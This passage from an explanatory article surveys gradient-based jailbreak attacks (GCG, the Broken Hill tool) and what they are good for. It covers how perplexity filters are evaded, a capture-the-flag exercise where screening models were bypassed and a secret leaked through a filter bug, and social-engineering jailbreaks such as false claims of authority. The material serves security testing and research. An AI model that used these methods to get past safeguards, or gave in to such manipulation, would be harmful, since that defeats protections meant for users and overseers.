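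Perplexity is much like the attacker's loss, but it is averaged and applied to the message instead of the reply. If a model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Suppose a 15-token request has that perplexity, and an attacker adds a 20-token suffix whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 5,000. The perplexity of the whole message rises to about 470.

Du and colleagues tested such a filter on 100 harmful requests. It cut GCG's success rate from 71% to 9% on Vicuna, from 28% to 4% on Qwen2.5, and from 7% to 3% on Llama 3. It did nothing against AutoDAN, which produces fluent text. Screening models also worked against GCG's gibberish, though unevenly. On Vicuna, Llama Guard only reduced GCG's success rate to 25% when it checked the incoming message, while two other screening models reduced it to zero. The attacker in these tests hadn't tuned the suffixes to get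 past any screening model.

Ordinary text can also have high perplexity. Lian and colleagues measured AdvBench requests without a suffix and found an average perplexity of 70 on Mistral, but one request scored 1,147. If a perplexity filter's threshold is low enough to catch every suffix, it will probably block some legitimate messages, while a higher threshold will let some attacks through.

Attackers can also adapt by making the search favour more natural text or by using a method that writes fluent prompts from the start. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 published defences by tailoring their attacks to each one, although they consider gradient-based attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend other methods. The search methods are also improving. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new GCG-type optimisers that outperformed more than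 30 existing ones.

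## How security testers use it, and what they use instead

The one documented demonstration of Broken Hill against a chatbot with layered defenses is a capture-the-flag exercise set in a music shop, which Derek Rush built at Bishop Fox. A capture-the-flag exercise is a security puzzle that a player wins by getting a hidden piece of text, in this case the shop employee's secret. The player has to get past a character check, two models that screen the question, a third that screens the answer, and a word filter.

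### The music-shop exercise

Rush used the same small model, Phi-3, for the employee and all three screening models so the exercise would run on ordinary hardware. He set the models' randomness to zero, which makes results easier to reproduce, and had the program show the player every screening verdict.

Working by hand, Ben Lincoln never got the whole secret out of Phi-3. In two of his published attempts, the employee gave roughly the first two-thirds correctly and made up the rest. In others, it produced an altered version, and the third screening model blocked the reply because coded text was unrelated to music. One message passed every check, but the reply was nonsense. Lincoln obtained the full secret after switching from Phi-3 to Mistral, and Rush suggests that the more capable model made the bypass possible.

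A plausible reason for this surprising result is that Rush had stored the secret in Base64, which encodes text as a long, meaningless-looking run of letters and digits. A model has to copy the whole run exactly to leak the secret, so Phi-3 may have kept part of it only because it copied the text badly. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Lincoln replaced all four models at once and also reworded his message.

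Mistral's winning reply contained the word "secret", and the word filter let it through. In the code that Rush published, the filter checks the last screening model's verdict, not the employee's reply. A tester could find this mistake by reading the code, without searching over tokens. Rush had already found another bug, in which text from the screening models leaked into the employee's memory of the conversation and caused odd answers. He writes that seeing the architecture and code would help testers find meaningful lines of attack when a client has paid for limited time. Lincoln suspected that the extra models might give an attacker more to work with.

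Cyber Security News reports that Bishop Fox also used Broken Hill on the exercise, with Phi-3. It says the work involved generating messages that make Phi-3 disclose the secret, getting past the screening models, and using the tool's filters so that the results pass the character check. It gives no success rate or running time and doesn't say whether the tool recovered the whole secret.

This is harder than attacking a single chatbot because one message has to make the first screening model answer "false" (this isn't a jailbreak), make the second answer "true" (a customer might ask this), and get the employee to give the answer the attacker wants. GCG can in principle optimize for several goals at once by adding up their losses, as Zou and colleagues did with several requests. Cyber Security News doesn't explain whether Bishop Fox did this or made separate strings and joined them. The third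 screening model is even harder to influence because it reads only the employee's reply.

The exercise also gives the attacker nearly every advantage. The player has the weights, the system prompts and the source code, and Broken Hill has its best record on the Phi-3 family. The source code also contains the secret, so a player could set the search to aim for a response that begins with it. In a client test, the tester wouldn't know the secret in advance unless the client had provided it. A success would show that the search can work despite character limits and screening models when the tester knows everything about them, but not how often the tool works or how well it does against a chatbot that the tester can see only from outside.

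It also can't show that the attack needed gradients, because people are good at this game without them. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a much larger version, run at an academic conference on machine-learning security. Teams built defences around secrets in system prompts, then attacked one another's defences. The attackers bypassed every defence at least once. Rush's puzzle had one designer and one attacker on record, his colleague.

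### When Broken Hill suits a job

A tester would choose Broken Hill when the client's application runs on an open model and the tester has a copy of that model and time for a long search. It would be a good choice for testing a hospital that hosts Phi-3 on its own servers and gives the tester its system prompt, but a poor one for a shop whose chatbot calls a closed model over the internet.

According to Cyber Security News, the Phi models run on a consumer graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, so a tester doesn't need to rent cloud servers. Search time is hard to predict, since one search may succeed within minutes and another may run for hours and produce nothing. A consultant with a week to test the whole application has to decide how much of that time to spend searching for one string. The search can run unattended, but this helps only if the consultant identified the model and its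 chat template correctly at the start.

A client's testing conditions can rule out Broken Hill even when the model is suitable. Geoff Walton, who tests applications for the security firm TrustedSec, writes in *LLMHaxor Update* (2026) that some clients insist that all testing take place on a machine they provide, possibly with no internet access. Testing tools often depend on a lot of other software, and Walton usually wants something that runs from his own user folder without special permissions. Broken Hill is a bad match for such a machine because it requires specific library versions and a lot of memory. The tester could run the search elsewhere and bring only the finished message, but the search works best with the client's exact system prompt, which the client may not allow off-site.

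These conditions also limit how far Broken Hill can become the "sqlmap of LLM testing". Sqlmap automates SQL injection, an attack on websites that put a visitor's input into a database query without handling it safely, which lets an attacker write input that the database treats as a command. In Synack's *Tricking AI to Enable SQL Injection Attacks*, a tester noticed that a single quotation mark in one field produced a database error, a classic sign of this weakness, and used sqlmap to investigate. Sqlmap sends its attempts to the client's live system and adjusts them based on the responses, whereas Broken Hill has to develop its attacks on a copy of the model. Bishop Fox can automate the tool's settings, but testers will still need the right weights.

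For testers who have the model's weights, the nearest alternative is nanoGCG, a small library from Gray Swan. According to Gray Swan's *nanoGCG* (2024), the library works with open models in the widely used Transformers framework and takes only a few lines of code to run on a new model or request. Gray Swan also offers it as a strong baseline for testing defences. A researcher who wants to change the algorithm would probably start with nanoGCG because it has less code to understand. Broken Hill makes more sense for a consultant who wants to run a known attack from the command line, keep offensive words out of the result and resume the search after a crash.

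### What testers use instead

Much of the work of testing a chatbot is getting messages to it and sorting through its replies, rather than inventing better attacks. Walton's own tool, LLMHaxor, is an add-on for Burp Suite, a program that testers use to intercept and alter web traffic. He wants to log in to the client's application, copy a few connection details and start sending test messages straight away. A small language model on his own machine then helps pick out the interesting replies. He complains about expiring sessions, access tokens and chat systems that stream their replies over a different kind of connection. Messages also have to be in the right format, or the tester may be testing the wrong layer of the application.

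Walton had expected newer software to make LLMHaxor obsolete. He names three tools for testing language models, PyRIT, Garak and Augustus, and says that connecting such tools to a client's application has become much easier but is still not "point-and-click". He doesn't mention Broken Hill or GCG. *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment*, from his employer TrustedSec, advertises a primarily manual service that focuses on how the model interacts with the web application around it.

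Neeraj Gupta of the security firm SpecterOps has a different complaint, about record-keeping. In *Jailbreaker* (2026), he describes testers who forget which message produced a reply, change the configuration between runs, or never check whether the model would have answered the plain request anyway. Ten requests and twenty techniques make 200 combinations, too many to track with screenshots and notes. His tool, also called Jailbreaker, runs a baseline next to each technique and keeps the settings, messages, replies and scores together, so a client can rerun the same tests after making a fix.

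The techniques Gupta lists include role play, requests hidden in encodings or other languages, and several methods in which one language model keeps rewriting the attack on another. The list doesn't include GCG. *Pitting AI Against AI*, a guide from another testing firm, Black Hills Information Security, also recommends using one language model to test another, with Microsoft's PyRIT. Gupta describes PyRIT as flexible building blocks for people who want to write their own automation, whereas Jailbreaker is for people who would rather start testing.

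*Breaking AI* (2025), a blog summary of a talk by Bishop Fox, describes testers who manipulate the model through language by adding emotional pressure, taking over the story or changing the context of a request. Even Bishop Fox doesn't present gradients as central to this work. The firm recommends judging the risk from complete conversations, whereas a GCG suffix is normally sent in a single message.

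Accounts of anyone outside Bishop Fox using Broken Hill are hard to find. This is weak evidence that nobody does, because consultants seldom publish what they ran against a client, and students and researchers may use a tool without writing about it. Still, other firms routinely mention sqlmap when they describe their work, and Broken Hill has no comparable public record.

### Do testers need gradients?

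Promptfoo, which makes software for testing language-model applications, offers GCG but advises most users against it. Its *Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG)* recommends the attack for dedicated research rather than routine testing, because it takes a lot of computing power and only about 2% of the suffixes it produces affect models like GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The 2% figure measures transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old closed model, so it has little bearing on an attack against a copy of the client's own model. It is also a rate per suffix. If each suffix had an independent 2% chance of working, at least one of 50 would work with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real suffixes aren't independent, since many exploit the same quirk, and each one takes computing time to generate. But a tester needs only one that works, so a low rate per suffix doesn't by itself make the attack useless. Promptfoo's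 stronger point is the computing time required, since a tester can try a role-play message in seconds.

Microsoft's testers reached a similar conclusion after working on more than 100 of the company's generative AI products. One of their main lessons was that breaking an AI system doesn't require computing gradients. Their experience is persuasive evidence of what is usually enough to find a problem, but it doesn't show a client how the system would hold up against an attacker who does compute gradients.

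Broken Hill works on open models, which are becoming more important. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that China has embraced models with downloadable weights, and that researchers think this is narrowing its gap with the United States. A company whose main chatbot is closed may also have an open screening model in front of it.

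Broken Hill therefore has plenty of possible targets, but testers may not need it, because open models are also easy to break in other ways. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested eight open models with automated attacks. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded between 25.86% and 92.78% of the time, depending on the model, two to ten times the rate for single messages.

Researchers at FAR.AI, an organisation that tests models' safeguards, got a more extreme result. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) used one short, fixed text to raise the share of harmful requests that a leading Chinese open model complied with from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%. Their method requires control over more than the user's message, so an ordinary chatbot customer often couldn't use it. Someone who runs the model on their own machine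 could, and would have no reason to run a gradient search first.

In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a 2026 podcast interview, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave says his organization has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open model. For closed models, FAR.AI combined published tricks into about 1,500 attacks and looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that get detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of the questions in one area of harm. It found hundreds against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at under $300 each, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave was surprised that many of the most effective techniques resembled "social engineering a rather credulous individual", such as false claims of authority or pressure not to refuse.

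Gleave also notes that the way models decline has changed. OpenAI now trains its models to respond helpfully but leave out the dangerous part, so a request about explosives might get a list of licensed professionals and a safety lecture. He says this is a problem for researchers who score a jailbreak by whether the reply starts with "Sure". It is just as much a problem for GCG, whose search aims for that kind of opening.

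Gleave and Matt Fredrikson, one of GCG's inventors and now the chief executive of Gray Swan, seem to disagree about transfer. According to CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026), Fredrikson said in a September 2026 interview that some jailbreaks people had found on small open models "transferred straight to frontier systems". If that still happened regularly, Broken Hill would be useful against closed models too. Gleave says that nonsense strings still work but that transfer has got worse as companies' training methods have grown apart. CyberScoop's summary gives no success rates or dates, and Fredrikson may have been talking about the results of the 2023 paper he co-wrote. The recent controlled experiments support Gleave's view.

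Gray Swan's business has also moved on from GCG. In Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, Fredrikson and Zico Kolter explain that the company now trains language models to attack other models. Kolter says that this system, Shade, did quite a bit better than people in a recent competition. Fredrikson says more cautiously that Shade finds more breaks in a fixed amount of time on particular tasks, but he doesn't consider it superhuman. The company needed lots of data from skilled human attackers to train Shade, and it still pays for that skill. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for tactics that break leading companies' models.

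*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, reports an automated attack on closed models from the UK AI Security Institute that gets past the strongest safeguards in commercial use without access to weights or gradients. This removes one of the older arguments for GCG, that the alternative was writing jailbreaks by hand.

Gradient search is still useful when persuasion nearly works. Gleave thinks the most potent approach is to start with social engineering, then use optimisation to make the result reliable. GCG allows this because the search changes only the suffix. The music shop would be a natural place to try it, because Lincoln's handwritten messages had already got Phi-3 to reveal part of its secret. Cyber Security News doesn't report whether Bishop Fox built on those messages.
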